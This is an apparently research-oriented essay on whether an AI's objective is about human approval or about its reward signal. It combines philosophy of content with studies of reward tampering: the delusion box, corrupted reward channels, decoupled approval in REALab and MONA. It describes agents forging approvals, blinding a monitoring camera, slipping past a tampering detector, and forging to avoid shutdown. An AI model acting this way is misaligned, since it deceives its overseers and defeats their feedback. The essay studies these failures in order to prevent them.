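Teleosemantics explains content by selection. Richmond, in *What really lives in the swamp*, summarizes it as the view that representation is a scientific kind whose members belong to it because of their selection history. In most versions, a thing's function is whatever it, or earlier things of its type, were selected for. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state can have the function of registering something even when it fails to do so.

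This gives a better answer to Fodor's question about what would have happened in training. Functions depend on what did happen, and the robot never pressed the button in training, so pressing it contributed nothing to S's survival. The history of selection therefore doesn't support the disjunctive reading, approval or tampering.

Teleosemantic theories disagree about which part of that history matters. Ruth Millikan emphasizes the systems that use a representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The slap is about danger because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. In the AI, the users of S are the parts that decide whether to leave an object on the pedestal or try another. If their decisions succeeded in training when S coincided with approval, S is about approval.

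David Papineau starts with desires, and so gives an account of the goal state, which most causal theories leave aside. He holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it, and this selection can be learning in which the effect was rewarding. On this view, if training favoured the AI's objective because it produced approval, the objective is for approval. Papineau then explains a belief's content, roughly, as the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire.

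On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual system's state is about what the system was selected for responding to. If the system was selected for responding to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a distant one, its state is about the distant one. Her theory covers only sensory states. If we extend it to S, then S is about approval, provided the AI learned to respond to presses as a means of responding to approval.

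Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows an output to get its function from learning rather than evolution. In the definitions that Egan quotes, an output can have the right sort of function because it contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it. The system must also produce the output robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Suppose the AI wins approval with large and small strawberries, in bright and dim light, and each approval strengthens the behaviour that won it. Winning approval is then one of the AI's functions, and S can represent approval by correlating with it in a way that helps the AI win it.

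### Approval and its signal

We could replace "approval" with "a press of the button" in each of these arguments. The two always occurred together in honest training, so AIs that got more approval also got more presses.

Fodor made a similar objection about frogs, which catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. If all the flies around a frog are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is, then snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, but its content shouldn't depend on which description we choose.

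Millikan and Neander have replied to such objections by asking what explains the animal's success. Rabbits with neurons that respond to dogs may also freeze at look-alikes, but only dogs eat rabbits, so dogs best explain why the neurons spread. For the strawberry AI, the same reasoning favours the view that its objective is about the signal, because the labeller's judgment affects training only through button presses.

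Neander's rule has the same problem, because whether approval was the end or the means depends on whether we look at the engineers or at the training algorithm. The engineers wanted the AI to respond to presses as a means of responding to approval. But the algorithm made the AI respond to approval only because doing so matched the signals.

Papineau has to choose among a longer series of effects. The AI puts a strawberry on the pedestal, the labeller approves, the button goes down, the machine stores a number, and the algorithm changes the weights. All of these happened because of the AI's objective and played some part in its selection. Papineau suggests choosing the most immediate effect at the level of explanation where the desire itself is a basic part. This might exclude the stored number, but it might also exclude approval, because the strawberry is on the pedestal before anyone approves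 of it.

We could look for selection outside the training algorithm. Suppose the engineers train 20 AIs and then cut open every strawberry. They discard three AIs that got the button pressed by presenting plastic strawberries, and keep the rest. Real strawberries now help to explain why the remaining AIs were kept, and we can say this without mentioning what the engineers intended. If the engineers also discarded AIs that pressed the button themselves, this would favour the reading that the objective is about approval rather than the signal. But if no AI cheated during training, the engineers had nothing to discard, and the tie remains. Honest training is therefore less useful for settling what the objective is about than training in which some AIs cheat and the engineers catch them.

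Arbital's apricot article considers training a single AI against tampering. The engineers repeatedly give it new ways to interfere with its reward, along with an extra signal that marks the resulting rewards as fake. They then switch off the extra signal and see whether the AI still pursues apricots as its abilities grow. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that the AI might learn only to avoid interfering in a particular way itself. He would be less confident that it would keep pursuing apricots if somebody else interfered with the button.

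The mechanism that training produces might also settle which of the candidates S is about. Neander holds that a perceptual state can be about something only if the system is causally sensitive to that thing. A frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value, so on her theory the frog represents something small, dark and moving, rather than food. If training made S depend only on the webcam picture, S couldn't be about presses. But it might be about anything that looks like a strawberry, in which case the plastic one would make S true.

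Arbital suggests aiming for roughly this kind of mechanism, in which the learning algorithm looks for a direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the labels, without using the AI's model of the labeller. A capable learner might get round this restriction by describing the object using properties so complicated that they amount to a model of what fools the labeller. Arbital suggests the problem may still be solvable, perhaps by limiting how complex the strawberry concept can become once the AI has learned it well enough. Its other proposals include having the AI ask which concept people meant and having it stick closely to what worked in training, down to buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.

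### What the designers meant

Under a causal theory, we can't appeal to intentions, so we can't break the tie by pointing out that the engineers meant the button to convey approval. Fodor objected to the same move in the case of the student, which would be to say that she learned to recognize dogs because her teacher intended her to.

Appealing to intentions seems more legitimate with artefacts. The height of the mercury in a glass tube can depend on both temperature and air pressure, so people can use the same tube as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and what it measures depends on the function they give it. Shea's definition also allows a system to have a function because somebody designed it to produce a certain output. On these grounds, we could say that S is about approval.

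S would then have derived content, which depends on the content of somebody else's thoughts. This is enough for a thermometer, which pursues nothing. But people can turn a thermometer into a pressure gauge without changing the mercury, and the engineers could announce that S now stands for presses without changing the AI or how it behaves. The announcement therefore can't determine whether the AI would have any reason of its own to fetch a real strawberry if it found that a robot had pressed the button.

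The robot's press is a malfunction by the engineers' standard, but the AI hasn't necessarily failed by its own. Parents may have a son because they want someone to take over the farm. If he becomes a dentist, he disappoints them, but he hasn't failed at anything he was trying to do. The engineers' intentions do affect what the AI pursues, through the training they choose, so we still have to ask what that training selected.

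*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) attributes to Daniel Dennett the view that even human beings have only derived content, and replies that his arguments don't establish this for thoughts. If Dennett is right, we can't dismiss S's content just because it is derived, but we would still have to ask whether a thing pursues the purpose it was made or selected for.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, shows how these can differ even when nobody designed anything. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, but a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. Those with the mutation enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state is about the absence of snorf.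 Pietroski thinks these kimu simply want to see red, and he predicts that they would eagerly walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf.

Millikan accepts that the state is about the absence of snorf. Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that a wish to avoid predators makes better sense of the climb than a wish to see red. But Pietroski's description is better for predicting where the kimu will go next. The same may be true of an AI that sends a robot to press the button. Its history might make S about approval, so that S is false when the robot presses the button. Even then, it would be safer to expect the AI to pursue presses.

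### Optimization and causal history

*Teleosemantics!*, by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, proposes a version of teleosemantics without its biological emphasis. It identifies the meaning of a symbol with what the symbol "has been optimized to accurately reflect". A map and a territory each carry information about the other, but on this account the map is about the territory, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the territory. In the laboratory, the training algorithm changed S to fit the button's signals, which suggests that S is about the signals. But the engineers had arranged the signals to fit the labeller's judgments, and had chosen a labeller whose judgments would fit the strawberries.

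Demski describes a similar series in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, in which evolution optimized a person, the person optimized a training algorithm, and the algorithm optimized a language model. He also discusses someone who says "wire" when he means a hose. We can correctly say both that the speaker means a hose and that "wire" doesn't mean hose, because the speaker and the linguistic community are trying to match the word to different things. If we apply this to S, S might mean a press relative to the training algorithm and approval relative to the engineers. The robot's press would then make S true in the first sense and false in the second.

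Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that we should explain the content of AI systems using externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system. They think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings and need adapting. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different data, the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of the causal history of its training.

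SmartCredit's history contains the same ambiguity as the strawberry AI's. The number 550 could represent how creditworthy Lucie is, or the score an assessor would have given her. The ambiguity matters less here because SmartCredit doesn't act to make its scores come true. It would matter more for an AI rewarded for raising people's credit scores, which could either help them pay their debts or bribe the assessor.

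### Swampman

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined an accidental collision of particles in a swamp that produces an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states aren't about anything. Many people find this very hard to believe.

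The corresponding accident for an AI would be a random number generator that happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained strawberry AI. Suppose S is about approval in the trained AI because of its training history. If both AIs then sent robots to press their buttons, S would be false in the trained AI and neither true nor false in the random one, although the same thing was happening in both machines. Two trained AIs could raise the same difficulty. If honest training and training full of robot presses produced the same weights, S might be about approval in one AI and about presses in the other, and an inspector who had only the weights couldn't tell which was which.

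Defenders of teleosemantics have several replies. Millikan and Neander argue that our intuition about Swampman is mistaken, and that having content depends on history, as being somebody's offspring does. Papineau says that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman can't refute it. Demski adds that a case requiring a miracle doesn't seem important for AI safety. He also suggests that Swampman's thoughts might soon acquire meaning as his brain adjusted them to his surroundings.

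Shea gives a similar answer, which Landau and Keren apply to language models. On his view, a new system can acquire content by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback. The random AI's state S could therefore come to be about approval if the AI learned from the labeller's honest feedback. But if the AI learned only from a robot's presses, it would be hard to see why S should be about approval.

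Demski also considers dropping the requirement of a history. On what he calls the structural view, something counts as optimized if assuming it serves a purpose helps us predict its features. Swampman's thoughts then have meaning from the start. But gas particles that briefly drifted into the shape "1+1=2" would mean something too. A commenter, James Diacoumis, objected that such a theory is no longer teleosemantics, because the history of optimization no longer determines content.

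The structural view would give S the same content in any two AIs with the same weights. To find that content, we would ask which purpose best predicts the AI's behaviour, including in situations that never came up in training. If the AI sends a robot to the button while a real strawberry is within reach, "it pursues presses" predicts this and "it pursues approval" doesn't. The AI's honest training would be only evidence of what S is about, and its sending the robot would be stronger evidence.

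## An agent that can feed itself false inputs

The AI in the laboratory had to send a robot across the room to get a false signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) describe an agent that can set its own inputs directly and work out which objectives would lead it to do so. Such an agent can know that a signal is false because it made the signal itself. How it acts on that knowledge is better evidence about its objective than anything Ruth's AI did, because Ruth's AI could not tell a forged approval from a real one.

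### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose inputs from the environment all pass through a device they call the delusion box. At each step, the agent acts on the environment and also gives the box a program, which the box applies to the inputs before the agent receives them. The first program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that, for example, always shows a reward of 1. Ring and Orseau compare four such agents, assuming that each has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

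The reward-seeking agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and each reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its input. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns at least P per step. Leaving it alone earns at most P × r + (1 − P), because the argument allows that honest work might earn the full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

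P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.6 per step, the agent will use the box by the time P passes 0.71. If honest work earns 0.95, P may have to reach 0.95. The agent only needs to overwrite the reward, not the rest of its input, so it could watch Ruth reject every translation and still receive a reward of 1 for each.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, but it recognizes the goal only by a pattern of inputs. It therefore has the box produce the shortest pattern it would recognize as the goal. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the pattern takes two steps to fake and five to earn, faking it is worth eight times as much, so the agent will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 8. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It sometimes mispredicts the real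 environment, so it has the box send a sequence it can always predict. Both agents stop observing the real environment, because the false inputs replace the real ones.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Because the agent wrote the box's program, it learns nothing about the environment from the box's output. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't consistently use the box, and that it may be the best design for a general AI. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that the agent's objective is too specialized for the variety of agents people will want to build. For example, it would be of little use to Ruth, who needs her contracts translated.

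The agents that use the box make no mistake by their own standards. Ring and Orseau defined each agent's success in terms of its inputs, and the box supplies those inputs. They remark that, from the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job. The reward-seeking agent's objective is about the signal by construction, so its behaviour can't show what an agent that sought approval would do.

### Objectives defined over a model of the world

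Hibbard's proposal starts with an example about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about their happiness, and he judged it by his model of the world rather than by what he could see at that moment. Watching a film would change what he saw but not this judgment, because he knows films are make-believe.

He therefore suggests building an agent that first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then has an objective about things in that model. In his main example, the environment contains three switches, *s*, *r* and *v*. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*, and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses *r*, which always repeats the previous position of *s*. At each step, *s* has a 1 per cent chance of departing from its usual sequence. The agent can also overwrite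 its own view of *s* and *v*, which serves as its delusion box.

Once the agent has learned the rules, it can always guess *r* as long as it keeps watching. If it blinds itself, it has to rely on what it last saw, and by Hibbard's rules its guess would be right about 96 per cent of the time after 7 unseen steps, 72 per cent after 70, and eventually 50 per cent, no better than chance. It therefore leaves the box alone to keep its guesses accurate. Hibbard admits that he offers examples and not a general proof. The result also depends on the 1 per cent chance, because in a fully predictable environment an agent with an accurate model could predict *r* just as well without watching.

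Like Ring and Orseau's agents, this agent receives only inputs, so it has no better access to the world than they do. Unlike them, it uses its inputs as evidence about something other than the inputs themselves.

Everitt and colleagues study this problem under the name input tampering, in which the reward function stays intact but receives false information. An agent tampers with its input if it changes the relation between its observations and the facts that matter to its task by more than the designers intended. Turning its head doesn't count, because the designers intended the agent to be able to change its view that way. A self-driving car tampers if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stops driving. On their grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that sees only four nearby tiles can add fake diamonds to its view. Once it has filled its view with them,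 it only has to visit the goal area to collect the maximum reward.

Their remedy, taken from Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. On the grid, the fakes disappear if the agent tries to add a fifth, so the agent has to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see later. A reward function based on those beliefs can then reward only real diamonds. This works only if the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going, since beliefs can't contain information the agent never received.

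The reward function also has to match the way the agent's model stores its beliefs. One model might store 90 per cent confidence that Ruth approved as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one model to the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. Engineers can therefore use this remedy only if they already know what the agent's internal states are about, which is what we have been trying to find out about S.

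Hibbard's version has a similar gap. The designers can't point to approval in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet, so they supply a description, and a program looks for something in the model that matches it. What it finds might be Ruth's judgment, but it might be the press of her button, or the number in memory, which is also part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some objectives defined over states of the world directly endorse self-delusion. (Wireheading, named after the rats with electrodes in their brains, is a common term for an agent's tampering with its own reward.)

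### Forgeries the agent foresees

Suppose the match succeeds, so that the objective is defined over Ruth's approval as the agent models it. The agent knows how to forge her messages. It predicts that a forgery would cause S without Ruth having judged anything, so it counts the forgery as a failure to win her approval.

The agent would rank a plan the same way if it included erasing its memory of the forgery. Afterwards it would believe that Ruth had approved, but it has to choose beforehand, when it knows she won't have. Tomasik (2014) thinks agents that fake their rewards differ from those that don't mainly in whether they judge an action by the standards they have before taking it or by those they will have afterwards. He compares this to a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. People who care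 about their families have a reason to refuse, because their families would have to manage without them. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says that experience with real AIs may prove it wrong.

If an agent's objective has the same content as S, the three readings of S make different predictions about what the agent will do when it knows a signal would be false. In this invented example, Ruth approves 70 per cent of the agent's translations, her messages get through 90 per cent of the time, and an attempted forgery works 65 per cent of the time. The figures are the agent's chances of meeting its objective.

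| Reading | Honest work | Forging | What the agent does with a signal it knows to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.70 | 0 | Avoids it, however reliable forging becomes |
| Disjunctive | 0.70 | 0.65 | Treats it as equal to approval, so works honestly here but forges if forging works more than 70 per cent of the time |
| Signal | 0.63 | 0.65 | Prefers it here, because forging delivers a signal more often than honest work does |

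The disjunctive and signal readings differ here because only the signal reading counts a lost message as a failure. An engineer who could vary how well forging works might be able to tell them apart.

These predictions assume that the agent has no other reason to forge or to refrain. An agent that wanted approval might forge one message to stop Ruth from shutting it down, so that it could win her approval later. An agent that wanted the signal might work honestly because it expected an audit.

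A forgery that the agent doesn't foresee can still fool it. If its model says that only Ruth could send such a message, the intruder's message will convince it that she has approved. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that errors in an agent's model of its environment carry over into an objective computed from that model. Tomasik likewise allows that an agent might wirehead by accident, through a bad update to its beliefs or a change to itself whose effects it didn't understand. But if this agent found out about the forgery, it would conclude that it had never won Ruth's approval, so its mistake is a misfire in the sense that the approval reading requires.

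### S and the objective can come apart

So far we have assumed that the AI's objective gets its content from S, so if S is about approval, the AI is after approval. That assumption is reasonable for Ruth's original AI, which has only S to guide it, but it fails for agents that know more.

S can be about approval while the objective is for S itself to occur. A man who wants to feel loved may take a drug that gives him the feeling, without believing that anyone loves him. Ring and Orseau describe a reward-seeking agent that receives both a reward altered by the box and accurate information about the true reward. It pursues the altered reward, but it need not have any false belief about how well it is doing. If S were about approval in an agent like this, a forgery would make S false and still meet the objective.

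The reverse is also possible. An agent like Hibbard's can treat S as evidence. S might then be only about the arrival of a message, while the objective is about Ruth's judgment. A forged message would make S true without meeting the objective.

So even a complete theory of what S is about would not settle what such an agent is trying to do. We also need a theory of what goals are about, and philosophers have developed several such theories for desires.

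### What a desire is for

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory defines desires by action. In its more sophisticated form, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. An agent that forges messages it knows to be false, and would use any means it thought would work, desires the signal. If it doesn't forge them because it doesn't expect forgeries to bring approval, that is evidence that it desires approval. A forgery that fools the agent changes neither disposition, so an agent that desires approval still desires it, and the desire goes unsatisfied.

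The theory seems to count too many things as desires. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves in just that way, but he doesn't want to double fault. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he doesn't enjoy it and can give no reason for it. An AI that set its reward to 1 whenever it had access to the memory might be more like this man than like an addict.

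Fred Dretske proposed in 1988 that an organism's desires determine which states of affairs drive its reward-based learning. According to the encyclopedia, Timothy Schroeder later developed this into a full theory. On that theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive such learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) retells an example from Schroeder's work with Arpaly. Juan, who is learning to dance, steps back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step, he wanted her to smile, and plausibly wanted the approval it signified.

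Suppose Juan's partner smiled only out of politeness. His brain represents her as approving, and he learns from it, but the representation is false and he hasn't got what he wanted. The approval reading describes a forged message in the same way. Now suppose an electrode produces the learning signal directly while his partner frowns. Pober explains that, on Arpaly and Schroeder's account, this part of the reward system can't misrepresent how much reward Juan is receiving, because receiving that reward consists in its activity. The reward is therefore real in their technical sense, although Juan still lacks her approval. *Pleasure and Desire* instead holds that pleasure represents how valuable something is to the organism, so pleasure from an electrode could be false.

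On Schroeder's theory, what an AI desires depends on which representations drive its learning. In a standard reinforcement learner, the reward number drives learning, whatever caused it, which favours the signal reading. If engineers instead compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about whether Ruth approved, a representation of her approval drives learning, which favours the approval reading. The theory therefore rightly distinguishes the two designs. But suppose engineers stop an AI's training before they put it to use. Oddly, the theory seems to imply that the AI then has no desires, because nothing drives its learning any more, even if it works for approval exactly as before.

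Pober argues that an organism's desires depend on the rewards its reward system expects, not the rewards it receives. He imagines Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. On the original theory, she had wanted frog legs, or something that tastes like them, all along. Pober thinks it is more natural to say she started wanting them after tasting them. The two theories also disagree about an AI that has never tampered with its signal but would find the results rewarding. It may already desire the tampered signal on the original theory, but on Pober's it doesn't until it has learned to expect a reward from tampering, much as Byrnes's agent stays with the button as long as it never tries the wire.

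### Two machines with the same workings

One objection threatens the whole attempt to predict tampering from content. Suppose two AIs have the same program, weights and memory. Apart from chance, they will respond to the same inputs with the same outputs, so if one would forge a message in a given situation, the other would too. Yet on many theories their states can be about different things, perhaps because a person trained one of them and a robot trained the other. Finding out what S is about would therefore not help someone who already knew how the machines worked to predict whether they will tamper.

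Chalmers (2025) discusses part of this objection in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that one could in principle predict everything an AI does from its algorithm and surroundings, without mentioning beliefs or goals, and that such predictions would often be better. But he thinks they would be hard for people to understand, wouldn't explain why the AI acted as it did, and would miss generalizations. In Ruth's office, forging a message, writing to the memory and pressing the button with a robot arm might have nothing in common as computations. The explanation "it wants the number" covers all three and leads us to expect a fourth method nobody has seen yet.

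This shows why talk of goals is useful, but not why facts outside the machine should help determine what the goals are. Some outside facts do matter, because whether an output is tampering depends on what the machine is connected to. The command that forges an approval on Ruth's network might order printer paper on another. But these facts are about the machine's current connections, and an engineer can check them without knowing how the AI was trained.

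For theories on which content depends on the environment, Chalmers suggests using narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. My word "water" refers to H2O and my twin's refers to XYZ, but we both think of "the clear liquid around here", which is enough to predict which tap we will turn on.

Another problem with the objection is that the readings differ partly in what they imply about how the machine works. Given a list of forged messages, one AI might delete those approvals from its records, while another might carry on as before. Two AIs that work the same way can't differ in this respect. So if the content of S depends on such dispositions, it can't vary unless the workings do, and knowing the content does help to predict tampering.

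The action-based theory of desire defines desires by dispositions, so it can make full use of this reply. A theory that identifies content with the purpose that best predicts a system's behaviour can too. Chalmers distinguishes theories based on what causes a state from theories based on how the system uses it, and the reply suits the second group better.

Fodor can use only part of it. If we hold the office fixed and change only the AI, how the AI works largely determines whether forgeries depend on approvals. But he also requires that approval has actually caused S. If one of our two AIs had received an approval and the other only an identical-looking forgery, they would have the same workings, but only the first could meet this requirement. Schroeder's theory has a similar limit. The AI's workings determine whether a representation drives learning, but something outside the theory has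 to determine what the representation is of.

Defenders of best test theory and most versions of teleosemantics can't use the reply, because those theories make content depend on the past. They can still say that history is good evidence. Engineers who caught and discarded every AI that cheated in training have some reason to expect the rest to behave honestly, and they may know far more about the training than about what the weights do. But if they could find out directly what an AI would do with a list of forgeries, knowing its history wouldn't improve their prediction.

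The weakness of this reply is that an AI can learn of a forgery only if one of its states is a belief about the forgery, and we still need to explain what makes it that belief. Chalmers describes a principle on which, roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. We can use this principle to work out beliefs and desires together from what the system does, but he notes that such theories often leave several interpretations open. An AI that removed the forged approvals from its records might want Ruth's approval, or it might want the number and expect an audit. We could test this with a forgery that nobody would ever discover, but the test would work only if the AI believed that nobody would discover it.

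## Simulated agents that can corrupt their overseer's feedback

Engineers can try to stop training from rewarding tampering even if they can't find out what an agent's objective is about. Researchers have tested ways to do this on simulated agents whose actions can change the feedback they learn from. In a simulation, the experimenters know both the overseer's actual judgment and the feedback the agent received, so they can count how often the two differ.

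### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues worked out much of the theory in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there.

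Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. Both numbers may be accurate. But the true rewards may instead be 0 and 0.4, with a corruption function that turns them into 1 and 0.6. We can build a mirror image of any world in this way, by subtracting every true reward from 1 and adjusting the corruption to compensate. The robot observes the same things in both worlds and so behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step on average, so it can't do well in both. From this, Everitt and colleagues prove that if any corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case loss is less than half that of the worst possible agent. (The loss is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew which world it was in.)

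An agent that aims at true reward can make the same mistake as one that aims at observed reward, even though their objectives have different contents. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes its estimate of true reward. By definition, the first agent's objective fits the signal reading, and the second's is close to the approval reading. Even in an easy environment, where good states are plentiful and at most two are corrupt, both agents can settle permanently in a state with the lowest true reward. The state that looks best may be the worst, and the second agent has no evidence of this. With ten states that might be corrupt, each agent would lose 0.9 per step in the worst case.

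An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot can check the shower's reward only with the sensor that the shower has broken. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" learning, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

They prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get either a report from a place known to be safe, such as the lab, or reports from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the most that may be corrupt. If *q* is 1, the agent needs three reports, because two accurate ones will outvote a false one. Two would be enough if they agreed, but if they disagreed, the agent couldn't tell which to believe. If there is no limit on *q*, even unanimous reports don't help, because every place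 might be corrupt in the same way.

For agents that can't get such reports, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the states that look good enough. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt and the environment is easy, the loss is at most about 0.06 per step. The robot would probably stay out of the shower without learning that the shower's reward was false.

### Judging one action and taking another

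*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applied decoupling to approval. The overseer gives each action a score that already accounts for its long-term effects, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected score. Without decoupling, the agent acts, the overseer scores that action, and a high score makes the action more likely. If the action raised its score by tampering, training makes tampering more likely.

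Until now, approval has meant a judgment of what the AI did. In decoupled approval, the overseer judges an action that the AI may not have taken:

1. The agent observes the current state, *s*.
2. It draws an action, *a*, from its policy, which gives each possible action a probability, and carries it out.
3. It independently draws another action, *k*, from the same policy and asks the overseer about it.
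4. The overseer scores *k*. The effects of *a* may corrupt this score before it reaches the training algorithm.
5. The algorithm uses the score it receives to make *k* more or less likely. The score gives no credit to *a*.

In symbols, the algorithm updates the policy by the rule

θ_new = θ + α × *d̃* × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, and *d̃* is the score received. The last term is the direction to change θ to make *k* more likely. Ordinary training uses the same rule with *k* equal to *a*.

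The guarantee covers corruption that adds the same amount to the score whichever action the overseer is judging. Since the agent draws *a* and *k* independently, the corruption raises every *k*'s score equally on average. This favours no action, so the average update is the same as it would have been without corruption.

Suppose Ruth's AI can either translate honestly or tamper, and does each half the time. Ruth would score honest work 0.8 and tampering 0.2, but tampering adds 1 to whatever score she sends. (These figures are invented.)

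| Action taken | Action judged | Ruth's score | Score received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tampering | Honest | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under ordinary feedback, only the top and bottom rows can occur. Tampering receives 1.2 and honest work 0.8, so training favours tampering. Under decoupled feedback, all four rows are equally likely, so honest work averages 1.3 and tampering 0.7. This gap of 0.6 equals the gap between Ruth's own scores.

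We can check this against the update rule. Let the policy have one adjustable number, *z*, which sets the probability of honest work through the logistic function, and let α be 1. The average change in *z* is −0.1 under ordinary feedback and +0.15 under decoupled feedback, the same as it would be with no corruption. A single update can still move *z* in the wrong direction, as in the bottom row, so the guarantee holds only for the average.

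The guarantee doesn't cover the direct write to memory, because the write replaces Ruth's score instead of adding to it. If tampering sets every score to 1, honest work averages 0.9 and tampering averages 0.6. Training still favours honest work, but less strongly, and an AI that always tampered would learn nothing.

The problem is worse if tampering adds 1 only when Ruth is judging tampering. If the AI tampers with probability *p*, tampering then scores 0.2 + *p* on average, while honest work still scores 0.8. Training favours honest work when *p* is below 0.6 and tampering when *p* is above 0.6. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suggest the method may still work if the agent rarely chooses actions that raise their own scores in this way.

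### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world. In their main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. The distance between two blocks in the world represents the feedback sent to the training algorithm, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing or throwing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

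A neural network, not a person, gave the approval scores. It had already learned the task from rewards no agent could alter, and its scores included no penalty for tampering. The researchers trained agents either by policy gradient, the rule given above, or by Q-learning, which estimates a score for each action and usually picks the action with the highest score.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
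|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward, not sent through the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the reduction in tampering came from training on approval of one action at a time, before decoupling was added. Agents trained this way gathered apples and tampered only when their route took them close to a block, which they then threw. Decoupling removed more than half of the remaining tampering. The best decoupled agent tampered as often as the agent whose reward didn't pass through the blocks (6 per cent). That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its tampering was probably accidental.

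The tampering detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that wasn't trained against it, but did badly when an agent was. That agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Each figure in the table averages only two training runs, but the gap between ordinary reward and decoupled approval is too large for that to matter much.

### Approval of single steps

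Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), which trains an agent one step at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to use its early steps to prepare to tamper with its feedback. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. An overseer who can't see the point of an odd preparatory step won't score it highly, even if she doesn't suspect tampering.

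The Camera Dropbox environment is a small grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box that goes in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole for a total reward of nearly 2. The forecasts come from a policy that does the task as intended.

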